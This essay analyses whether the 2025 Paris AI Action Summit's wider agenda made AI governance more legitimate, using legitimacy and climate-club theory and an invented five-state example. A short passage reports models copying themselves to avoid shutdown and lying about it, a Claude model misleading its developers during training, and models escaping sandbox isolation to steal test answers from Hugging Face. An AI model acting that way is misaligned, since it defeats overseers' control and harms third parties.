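# Did the Paris AI summit's wider agenda make AI governance more legitimate and inclusive?

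## The Paris summit and the case for its wider agenda

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in May 2024. The first two dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and with catastrophic risk. The term covers very large harm, for example from a weapon of mass destruction that someone builds with an AI system's help, or from a system that people can no longer control. The Paris summit covered these subjects alongside work, culture, the environment and AI for the public interest, and its hosts invited far more people.

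None of the three summits could bind anyone. Their statements matter only to the extent that governments and companies feel they had a part in them and then act on them, which is why the choice of subjects and guests has caused so much argument. The organisers of the Paris summit and several outside writers defended its wider agenda as more inclusive. Their argument, called the inclusion defence here, began as a complaint about the earlier summits.

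### Bletchley and Seoul

The British hosts deliberately kept their summit small, capping it at 100 people from about 30 countries, chiefly those with more advanced AI capabilities, according to Laura Caroli's briefing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *France's AI Action Summit*. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) describes it as a call for international cooperation on frontier models, criminals' use of publicly available models, and possible risks to humanity's survival. A handful of companies also promised governments early access to new models for safety tests. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body to run such tests, and several other countries soon founded their own.

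Some people involved in the Bletchley summit already wanted more countries to take part, at least in the science. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank whose staff worked with the British government on the summit, had argued for an international panel of experts that would engage countries from every part of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern machine learning, later led the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

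Even before the Bletchley Park summit began, critics complained about its narrow subject and dismissed it as alarmist. On the opening day Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in a London speech whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who attended the summit, found the focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that talk of existential harm drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. So people were already calling for a broader agenda before France took over the series, including researchers who had studied AI's harms for years.

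The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 took place partly online and drew fewer people. Only ten countries and the EU signed its leaders' text. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise by sixteen companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems. The companies came from the United States, France and elsewhere, but only one, Zhipu, was Chinese. South Korea had also dropped "safety" from the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core pillars of the programme. The agenda therefore began to widen beyond safety in Seoul, and France widened it much further.

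### Five tracks in place of one subject

France divided its summit into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public-interest AI means systems built and run mainly for collective well-being, often with open data and tools. Sustainability was also a priority. The French Foreign Ministry's official summit page, *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, AI that does less damage to the environment, and global governance that is "both effective and inclusive".

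The "trust" track covered what remained of the Bletchley agenda. The sessions ran in parallel, so no delegate could follow all five. The programme did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. The hosts also did not seek new pledges from companies. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, thought companies had already made plenty and wanted to make those compatible with each other and with regulation.

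Bouverot took a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s and later ran the trade association of the world's mobile operators, a job she has said was also diplomacy. In a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes, she gave two reasons for the new name. The first was that safety tends to focus attention on risks, which keeps people from being "on the front foot", and the second was that after two summits, hosts need to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". The second reason is about getting things done, and someone who wanted firmer action on safety could have accepted it without accepting the first, which is a judgement about the subject itself.

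France prepared on a much larger scale than Britain had. About 30 countries and international institutions sat on a steering committee. More than 800 people from companies, universities and non-governmental organisations joined contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, and partners held about a hundred events around the world. The summit closed a week that included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day at Station F, a large start-up campus. Caroli puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

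*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, compares the design France had in mind to the Conferences of the Parties, the annual UN climate meetings. The comparison helps to explain the design's appeal and its drawback, since climate conferences give almost every state a seat and move slowly as a result.

### The defence in its makers' words

The reasoning behind the French agenda goes back at least to a government-appointed AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, summarises the commission's report in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024). The report largely dismissed the gravest risks of frontier AI as hype. The commission also suspected that talk of such risks helps to justify barriers to entry that let the dominant companies,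 most of them American, consolidate their lead. One of its examples was a US order that made providers of computing power report to Washington when foreigners used it to train powerful models. To the commission, this looked like a way to slow other countries down and spy on them. Pouget adds that the United States had also put reporting duties on its own AI companies, but this seems not to have swayed the French.

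The inclusion defence is persuasive largely because of this suspicion. If a narrow focus on catastrophic risk leads to rules that only rich incumbents can satisfy, it excludes other countries from the technology as well as the meeting.

In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot said, "We're broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park." She thought the British summit had caught "a bit of a science fiction moment", at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and that the world had since moved on of its own accord to AI's tangible effects. Asked about an AI system that escapes human control, she answered, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She chose subjects based on scientific consensus, "whatever level of consensus is reached".

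This is a sensible rule for a forum of a hundred countries, and it also means that a risk should get more space on the agenda as the evidence for it grows. But her remark about loss of control went further than the rule allowed. She could fairly have said that there was no consensus, because experts disagreed widely about how likely the danger was, but some evidence did exist. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that several leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown, and that some lied about it when questioned. In the same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a version of Claude strategically misleading its developers during training. The set-ups were artificial and the attempts at copying failed, but the findings bore directly on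 the risk of losing control.

The French position did not last. In July 2026, OpenAI models got round the barriers that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that models acting outside their designers' limits are a very real threat.

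Bouverot (2025) made a warmer and more political argument for a general audience in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, a Project Syndicate opinion article. She addressed everyone who does not want to live through a revolution led entirely by "a handful of tech giants". She wrote that every country should have access to "sovereign and secure" AI, and that on her travels she had found a wish, strong in Africa and Asia, to play a real part in developing the technology and not only buy it. She had invited thousands of people from over a hundred countries with that in mind. The article mentions loss of control only in one clause of its opening paragraph, alongside concentrated power, jobs and the environment.

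New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) records that Macron and Bouverot opened the summit by emphasising inclusivity and consensus. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, then endorsed the non-binding Paris Statement, but the United States and Britain declined. Three months later, the French Foreign Ministry wrote in a memo, *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), that the statement had allowed developed and emerging countries to unite around a common vision of AI serving the public interest. The memo also records that France had tried to widen the subject "beyond risks".

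### Support from outside

Pouget had made much of this case in July 2024, seven months before the summit. His main point was that many countries worry most about missing AI's opportunities, so openness and innovation inspire them more than a focus on future risks. He also thought France could plausibly lead such countries. It had influence in the EU, the OECD and the UN, and like most states it could not take the strength of its own AI industry for granted. China and India often found France easier to deal with than Washington or Brussels. In May 2024 France and China issued a joint declaration on AI governance. According to Neuillé, it covered safety and existential risks, which suggests that France could also work with non-Western countries on the issues that were the focus of the Bletchley summit.

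Pouget's support depended on France convincing others that its concerns were genuine and that it was not simply protecting its own future champions. France would also have to do more than deny the danger, because public and expert opinion favoured caution, it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and EU law required it to regulate misuse and loss of control in powerful models. Pouget wanted an "affirmative vision" of AI's risks that included concentrated power, disruption of work and the erasure of languages. He warned that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise allies.

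Support after the event was less conditional. An unsigned essay on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade for developing countries, called the summit a success that had brought clarity to the debate. It acknowledged that the refusals of Washington and London looked like a diplomatic failure, but pointed to a stronger role for the UN, language that left each country in charge of its own path, and a turn from "speculative long-term risks" to innovation, jobs and the public good. *The Paris AI Summit*, an Oxford commentary by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, judged the summit a missed opportunity overall but called the move away from the rhetoric of existential threat "a welcome shift". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw the start of a shift from the traditional centres of power towards a more collaborative approach. In *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh"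 at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025), Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, said that "the right people are here from around the world" and expected them to keep discussing safety even if the official results were thin.

### Three claims, one of them without an owner

These statements combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. The simplest claim is that the wider agenda brought in countries and groups that Bletchley and Seoul had left out. The organisers say this openly, and attendance records can test it, but those records do not show whether the newcomers had any influence.

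Another argument for the wider agenda is that more governments, including China, India and many developing states, signed the Paris Statement because it dealt with matters they cared about. The foreign ministry's memo comes close to making this argument. The causal link is hard to establish. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so its signature in Paris cannot by itself show that the new subjects won it over. Governments may also sign a short text that requires little of them, whatever it covers.

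The third claim is that a broader agenda gives work on catastrophic risk a wider and longer-lasting base of support. This claim matters most to people concerned mainly with those risks because, if it is true, the apparent demotion of safety in Paris would benefit that work in the long term.

No organiser appears to have argued that widening the agenda would strengthen international work on trust in AI. The two closest texts do not make this argument. The official summit page describes the meeting as building on the advances of Bletchley and Seoul. The memo has one sentence that mentions anticipating "the most extreme risks" together with deepfakes, fraud and data theft, and it calls for ambitious international work on trust in AI.

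A later document supports the same conclusion. Macron hosted a meeting on frontier AI in November 2026, where participants issued a declaration listing the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for it. The list in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and a UN Security Council meeting that September, but not the 2025 Paris summit. The list is open-ended, so the omission may mean little, but the French government had an obvious chance to mention its own summit if it believed the summit had laid the groundwork for safety work. The full text, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces, also names loss of control, a risk absent from the 2025 programme.

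Some of the summit's warmest supporters instead valued it for giving AI safety less attention. The essay on eTrade for all approves of the Paris Statement's "very weak recognition" of safety, and predicts that the end of the Bletchley narrative will have far-reaching consequences for organisations that work on AI safety. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed an opportunity to push existential risk to the margins "once and for all".

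Mark MacCarthy's position is more specific than his title suggests, though. The Georgetown University scholar wanted to drop worries about AI escaping human control, which he regards as science fiction. But he wanted governments to keep testing models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, which are catastrophic risks by any ordinary definition. He approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute shortly after the summit. He argues that the Bletchley agenda's work on these threats will last longer without its concern about loss of control. That argument relies on a narrower safety agenda, not on the extra tracks on work or culture.

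There is still a good argument for the third claim, even if nobody in the French government made it. Most countries have no frontier developer. If their main fear is missing out, a forum about the hazards of other countries' products offers them little, and they will stay away or send someone junior. Putting jobs, languages and energy on the agenda gives them a reason to come and to keep coming. Their officials then meet safety researchers, some of the officials learn enough to judge the evidence, and more governments support demands for stricter testing.

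A safety process that depends on a single powerful government lasts only as long as that government's interest in it, and a broad membership also reduces this risk. Bletchley had relied on strong American support. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and on 11 February his vice-president, JD Vance, told the leaders in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by handwringing about safety".

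Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, suggested that Paris might attach conditions to initiatives that spread AI's benefits, so that countries receiving help would commit to good safety practice. This is issue linkage, in which a party makes a concession on one subject in return for a gain on another, and it would have made the argument for the wider agenda much stronger. Anderljung also wanted more Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments and some way of checking that companies kept them.

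Without a link of that kind, the reconstruction depends on the risk staying visible as participation widens. In Paris it was visible mostly at side events. Caroli found lively ones on frontier AI, including some about loss of control, and Bengio was at many of them, but the official documents and the leaders' speeches played down safety. Many of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had complied with them, yet none presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead. An official who came to Paris for the track on work would have had to seek out the safety researchers to meet them.

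Critics saw the summit as what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "missed opportunity". They argued that AI capabilities had risen fast since Bletchley, but governments had used their one regular meeting on the subject to talk about something else. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* adds that the organisers relegated Bengio's safety report to a side event. It also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called the Paris Statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

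### The 109 billion euros

The critics also suspected that France had shifted the summit's focus away from safety to promote its own industry. Andrea Miotti, director of Control AI, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, thought the French were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair".

Much of the evidence comes from Macron's own speech at the close of the first day, which the French government has published as Macron (2025), *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. He celebrated 109 billion euros of private investment in France, much of it for data centres, and praised the country's engineers, its 35 sites ready for construction and its nuclear power. He said that his American friend liked to say "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He urged European companies to buy European and promised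 data centres the same fast-track treatment that had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral. He told his listeners that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that this was "exactly what this summit is about". The inclusive message that he shared with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and his co-chair, came in the closing lines.

Macron's audience explains some of this. He was speaking to investors and entrepreneurs, and he left regulation and the public interest for the next day's session with heads of state. But the commercial aim was also official policy. Bouverot's article describes the summit as "a unique opportunity for France to showcase its innovation ecosystem". The foreign ministry's memo lists achievements on inclusive governance alongside investments, headed by 50 billion euros from MGX, an Emirati fund, for a campus and data centre in France. One of the priorities it sets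 out for French economic diplomacy on AI is to forge standards that favour French companies. Pouget had warned against giving this impression.

France's mixed motives do little to weaken the first two claims, because they don't change who attended or who signed. The commercial aim may even have helped. Caroli observes that the size of the Paris meeting made consensus much harder but suited France's wish to attract interest and investment. The hosts therefore had a selfish reason to send more invitations. Britain had its own interests at Bletchley, too. The essay on eTrade for all describes Britain as having staked much of its digital diplomacy on becoming a hub for AI safety research. If the host's interests were a reason to dismiss Paris, they would also be a reason to dismiss Bletchley.

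The organisers' motive matters more where the defence depends on their own judgement. Bouverot's view that there was no evidence for loss of control suited the French government, which had a national champion in the start-up Mistral AI and had tried to soften the EU's AI Act on behalf of companies like it. She may have held the view sincerely, and her commission had reached it before the summit. But it still needed support from people without a stake in French industry, and Bengio's report, published days before the summit, did not provide it.

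The investment drive was also somewhat at odds with the promise of sovereign AI for every country. The appeal to "choose France" was a bid for capital, chips and engineers in a competition that most of the invited countries were bound to lose. Current AI, the foundation launched at the summit to spread public-interest AI, started with about 400 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the sum that Macron announced for France. Private investment in data centres and grants for public datasets serve different purposes, so the ratio can't show whether the promise was sincere, but it gives an idea of the summit's emphasis.

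Kak and Myers West, who shared the summit's public-interest aim, were delegates from a research institute that is critical of the large technology companies. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* argues that the summit was meant to interrupt the boosterism around AI, but that arms-race rhetoric was about to eclipse that purpose to the benefit of narrow industry interests. Their objection is harder for the organisers to answer than the safety campaigners' objection, because they accept the wider agenda and doubt that the hosts would put it first.

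The commercial motive is a serious problem for the claim about durability. Work on catastrophic risk can subject AI developers to outside tests, delayed releases and perhaps limits on what they may build. A host courting those developers has a reason to give the subject less attention, however many countries are present, and the newcomers had come for other things. The reconstructed argument holds only if someone inside the larger forum has both the standing and the wish to keep raising the issue. In February 2025 the American government had no such wish, Britain had refused to sign the summit declaration, and the French president was seeking investment.

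## What theories of legitimacy and cooperation predict

Political scientists have studied the choice between a small group that agrees on a lot and a large group that agrees on little, in the European Union, in world trade and above all in climate negotiations. Their work helps identify what would have to be true for the inclusion defence to hold.

### Having a say and solving the problem

In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf writes that people who regard an institution as legitimate feel obliged to comply with its decisions, even when these go against their interests and they could easily get away with ignoring them. He argues that modern democracies earn this acceptance in two ways. Input legitimacy comes from trust that decisions respond to what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from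 trust that decisions solve the problems the governed share.

The inclusion defence rests mostly on input legitimacy. Bouverot's argument was about who got to take part. Critics such as Amodei and Russell cared mostly about output, so inviting more participants would not have changed their minds. This is one reason the two sides have so often failed to address each other's arguments. The division isn't perfect, because the claim about durability concerns results, and Kak and Myers West complained about industry influence, which Scharpf would count as a threat to either kind of legitimacy.

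Scharpf argues that a national democracy cannot fully make up for a poor record on one kind of legitimacy with a good record on the other, and that a decision needs more legitimacy the more it hurts. For decades hardly anyone questioned the EU's right to make policy, because its governments mostly adopted measures that nearly all of them supported. But this also left them unable to act where important interests clashed.

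The Paris Statement is not binding, so it needed little legitimacy. The goodwill earned by inviting many participants would matter only later, when someone proposed a rule that delayed the release of a profitable model or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. The signatures do not show whether taking part made the governments that signed more willing to accept such a rule.

Large attendance is also weaker evidence of input legitimacy than it looks. Scharpf traces the legitimacy of an international agreement to governments and parliaments that voters can remove, but voters can't remove some of the governments that were in Paris, including China's. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process between input and output is. A government can attend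 a summit and sign its statement without having had a chance to change the draft.

### Does a wider agreement have to be shallower?

The usual worry about large agreements is that they trade depth for breadth, because each extra party weakens them. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) concludes that large agreements tend to end up deeper if a small, committed group of states starts them and admits others later.

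Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water and vote on a single limit. Line them up from the strictest to the most lenient. Under majority rule the state in the middle gets its way, so a pact of all eleven adopts the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five strictest form a pact, they adopt the limit that the third prefers, which is much tougher. (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume a two-thirds majority, but the logic is the same.)

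Gilligan objects that the result depends on everyone having to accept the same limit. Many treaties set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did. He therefore built a bargaining model in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and each limit must leave that member willing to sign and comply. In this model the trade-off disappears, because adding a reluctant state never leads the other invited states to do less and can get them to do more.

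One of his numerical examples shows why. Without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the fifth reduces it to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its own pollution by only a third. Three of the cleaner states emit 0.11 each under the larger treaty, compared with 0.33 under the smaller one, because they get something from the dirtiest state in return. The fourth, which proposed the treaty, cuts slightly less than it did in the smaller one.

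The trade-off applies almost exactly to an AI summit declaration, because everybody signs the same text and the least willing signatory can hold out for weaker wording. With separate commitments, countries with frontier developers could promise strict testing while the others promised something lighter, such as reporting incidents, and nobody would have to weaken the first promise to get the second.

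Gilligan admits that the dirtiest state in his example would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying the cleaner water for free. In his model, it signs only because every invited state must agree before anything happens, so refusing just prolongs the bargaining. But at an AI summit, the others can go ahead without the states that refuse, as they did in Paris without the United States and Britain.

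The other difficulty is that catastrophic risk may not add up the way pollution does. Even a small cut in pollution by a heavily polluting state always helps, but one careless AI developer might be enough to cause a disaster. If so, lenient duties for a country with a capable developer could undo much of what the stricter countries achieve. Companies might even move there. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, notes in his review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that companies tend to seek out permissive jurisdictions.

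The historical evidence is mixed, even for a single institution, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to Gilligan, its founders invited a wide range of states, some of them very protectionist, and apparently did not worry that this would hold the rest back. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of trade flows, found that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were deepest when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, their effect on trade faded until it was no longer statistically significant.

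Both can be right, since founders may be unconcerned about breadth and still be worse off for it later. Gilligan also mentions that many later members of the GATT were former colonies that joined almost automatically. The fading effect may therefore have had as much to do with easy terms of entry as with the number of members. The terms of entry in Paris were even easier, so this explanation offers the organisers little reassurance.

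### What makes a small club grow

Climate researchers have made the most developed case for negotiating in small groups, because they spent decades watching UN talks stall. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, separates three arguments for such "clubs". The simplest is that a few governments bargain more easily than two hundred, because they have fewer interests to reconcile and less reason to posture behind closed doors. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all parties failed to produce the expected treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political accord that later UN agreements drew on.

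A club can also give its members benefits that it withholds from outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join and obey the rules. Falkner's remaining argument is that a forum's legitimacy also depends on great powers accepting it, because they can leave. A club that recognises their special position while tying them to the wider process may keep them involved. This counts against the inclusion defence, because a reform that makes a forum fairer in the eyes of developing countries may make it less attractive to a country that owns most of the technology under discussion.

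Falkner doesn't expect clubs to overcome the deep conflicts of interest that block an ambitious climate treaty. He also shows how hard it is to decide who belongs in a climate club, and the proposals he covers range from two members to twenty.

David Victor, in *The Case for Climate Clubs*, argues for small groups designed to take in new members and link up with one another over time. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, used computer simulations to find when such clubs would grow. In their model, a few enthusiastic countries start the club and reluctant ones decide whether to follow. Under some conditions, the United States or the EU could start a lasting club alone, but China could not. It also helps if founders promise to do more on condition that others do too. Earlier research had found that unconditional promises typically have no effect on what followers do,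 or even a negative one.

The club also has to offer its members a benefit. Hovi and colleagues chose preferential trade, available only to countries that cut their emissions. This is a form of issue linkage, the kind of bargain across subjects that Anderljung wanted from Paris. Access to a market becomes more valuable as the market grows, so the model can produce a snowball effect in which the countries that need the least persuading join first and make membership more attractive to others.

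The benefits of an AI club may not grow with membership in the same way. Hovi and colleagues point out that each new member makes privileged access to a new technology less valuable by reducing the competitive edge it gives. This matters to a government that wants to get ahead of its rivals, but much less to one that wants better hospitals or a model that handles its languages. In this respect, the French emphasis on public-interest AI looks like a good choice for a club that hopes to grow.

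A public-interest programme is a poor bargaining tool because its open datasets and tools are available to everybody, including governments that promise nothing in return. Only its grants, computing time and training places can serve as rewards for good safety practice, and withholding even those would also harm the provider. Hovi and colleagues report the economist Scott Barrett's objection that treaty members rarely keep jointly developed technology from outsiders because doing so would hurt the members themselves.

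Real climate clubs have also achieved less than simulated ones. Hovi and colleagues cite a review of seventeen climate clubs that found they were little more than forums for political dialogue. Charlotte Unger, in *Climate club politics*, describes a gap between the clubs' idealised potential and their achievements. The claim that a smaller Paris summit would have produced strict safety rules therefore also needs evidence.

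### An illustration with five states

In this invented example, five states would accept AI safety rules with a stringency of at most 8, 7, 6, 3 and 2. They hold 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the world's frontier capability, respectively. If all members of an agreement must follow the same rule, the least willing member sets its stringency. The agreement's annual effect is the rule's stringency multiplied by the share of capability it covers.

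A club of the first three states agrees on a stringency of 6 and covers 85 per cent of capability, so its effect is 6 × 0.85 = 5.1. If the other two states join and every member has a veto, the agreement covers all capability but its stringency drops to 2, so its effect is 2 × 1 = 2. Widening the club in this way adds 15 per cent of capability but cuts the effect by more than half.

Now suppose that the wider agenda includes something the last two states want, and that they get it only if they accept stricter safety rules. If this raises each of their limits by 3, all five states can agree on 5, with an effect of 5, slightly less than the club's. Admitting the fourth state but not the fifth gives the best result, 6 × 0.95 = 5.7, so even with linkage, leaving a state out can be more effective than full membership.

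If the largest state then leaves the five-member pact, the pact's effect falls to 2.5, but the same departure would cut the small club's effect from 5.1 to 2.1. Losing a big developer is bad for any agreement, so the loss counts against the wider agenda only to the extent that the agenda made it more likely.

An agreement can also make up for modest rules by lasting longer. If the club has a 0.8 probability of surviving from each year to the next, its expected lifetime total is 5.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25.5. The five-member pact without linkage achieves only 2 a year, so it would need a yearly survival probability of about 0.92 to reach the same total. It would then last almost 13 years on average, compared with 5 for the club.

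| Agreement | Stringency | Share of capability covered | Effect per year | Yearly survival needed for a total of 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three states | 6 | 85% | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| All five, no linkage | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| All five, with linkage | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| First four, with linkage | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 0.78 |
| Linked pact after the largest state leaves | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.90 |
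| All five, each at its own limit, no linkage | 2 to 8 | 100% | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The last row illustrates Gilligan's point. If each state commits to its own limit, the reluctant states add a little to the total without reducing what the others contribute. But the total is valid only if safety adds up across countries, an assumption that one careless developer could undermine.

Durability also helps only if there is enough time for it to make a difference. Over the first three years, the club would be expected to achieve about 12.4 and the unlinked pact about 5.5, even with its better chance of survival. Someone who expects the greatest dangers from AI within a few years should therefore give a forum's durability much less weight than someone who expects them over decades.

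The claim about catastrophic risk holds only if the wider agenda brought real linkage, or if the wider forum is far more durable than a narrow one would have been. In either case, the forum has to keep the largest developers involved. Adding subjects that more countries care about does not change the limits in the example unless the benefits depend on safety practice. Whether they did in Paris depends on what governments signed.

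### Two tracks and a price for the benefits

Shortly before the Paris summit, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), thirty researchers and policy specialists recommended splitting the summits into two tracks to achieve both depth and breadth. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. A core group of leading AI countries would run it and set its agenda, and the main AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society. The host would set its agenda, and many more participants would be invited. The paper recommended that any political declaration concentrate on Track 1.

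Velasco and colleagues gave several reasons for keeping the summits focused on advanced AI. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN already discussed AI in general, but no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. A smaller group was more likely to reach concrete results. Countries with fewer resources already had a place in the global institutions that dealt with broader questions, so the summits did not need to duplicate those institutions. They found the French model interesting as a way to widen participation, but feared that covering so many subjects would bring in many more technology companies and draw the talks into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

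Velasco and colleagues list fifteen countries and the EU as possible Track 1 members. China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are included, but no country from Africa or Latin America is. Bletchley had included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile. On catastrophic risk, the two-track summit would thus have been less inclusive than Bletchley, which the French thought too narrow. Track 1 members would also choose the hosts. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that this could seem exclusive and wanted to review the membership criteria periodically. Two of them worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place in the core group, but others worked at Chinese institutes and universities, so this was not simply a Western plan.

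Scharpf, who favoured letting groups of willing EU members go ahead without the rest, as they had with the euro, asked two questions that also apply to such a design. Would the group's actions harm the countries outside it, and would those countries undermine its aims? In frontier AI, outside countries are unlikely to undermine the group as long as it includes nearly all the leading developers. Whether the group harms them depends on what it decides. Stricter tests for its own companies would do little harm to anyone else, but limits on who may buy advanced chips or use powerful models would fall largely on countries without a seat. The French AI commission had suspected that the safety agenda would lead to this.

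Splitting the subjects also makes it harder to trade one for another. If one group negotiates about safety and another about access to AI's benefits, nobody can offer access in exchange for safety. None of the memo's recommendations makes benefits from Track 2 depend on safety practice, but Anderljung, one of the memo's co-authors, separately suggested making help with AI subject to safety conditions.

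His proposal would work best with countries like the fourth state in the example, which have some capability and want more. Most recipients of such help have no frontier developer, so their promises would not restrict the riskiest work. They could still influence it indirectly by setting conditions for the AI systems they buy or the data centres they host, or by supporting stricter rules at the UN. To influence the United States or China, though, the bargain would have to include something those countries want, and public datasets in foreign languages are unlikely to be enough.

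### What the models leave open

These theories treat each government's position as given, or as something a reward can shift. The best argument for a broad forum also depends on officials learning about safety once they attend. Neither Gilligan nor Hovi and colleagues model this learning, so the only way to find out whether it happens is to look at what governments did afterwards. Theory also cannot provide the survival probabilities, or show whether a state refused to sign because of the agenda or because of an election at home.

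The example also assigns frontier capability to states, when private companies hold most of it. Chesterman argues that nobody can separate the design of institutions from the distribution of power. A few firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while states control markets, infrastructure and key supplies, and perhaps neither group has much reason to use its power for a common purpose. He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives and a hundred belonged to none, which strongly supports the complaint about exclusion.

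Chesterman thinks major changes to global institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. If he is right, there is a better argument for inclusion than any its defenders used. A frightening incident might raise every state's limit to at least 6. In the example, a pact that already included all five states could then adopt that level and achieve 6, compared with 5.1 for the club. The club could also admit new members then, which is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would advise, but it would have to negotiate their entry during the emergency.

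## Who signed, compared with the earlier summits

About twice as many states signed the Paris Statement as had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Defenders of the wider agenda take this as evidence that more governments will back a text on AI if it deals with jobs, energy and access as well as danger. The official lists confirm the increase but give much weaker support to this explanation, because most of the new signatories were European and Britain had invited so few governments to Bletchley.

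### Why the totals differ

Press reports and commentaries put the number of signatories at between 57 and 64. Much of the variation arose because the French presidency, the Élysée, issued two lists. The first version of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered lines. It names 57 states, listing Estonia twice and omitting Cambodia. The other 15 lines are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, Hugging Face and a European consumers' association. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces this list, including the duplicate entry.

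The other list accompanies the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and also appears on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). It has 60 signatories, made up of 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Unlike the first list, it names Estonia only once, includes Cambodia, and leaves out companies, charities and UN bodies. Cambodia may have signed late, or the Élysée may have left it off the first list by mistake. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) notes that on the day the Élysée thought more countries could still sign.

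The best figures are therefore 58 states, or 60 signatories including regional bodies. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 states. Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* lists 57 countries plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission, which also makes 60. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* gives 57 states, which matches the first list.

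HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a count of 60 in its opening sentence and 64 further down. The second figure may be the sum of the 57 states and seven intergovernmental bodies on the first list.

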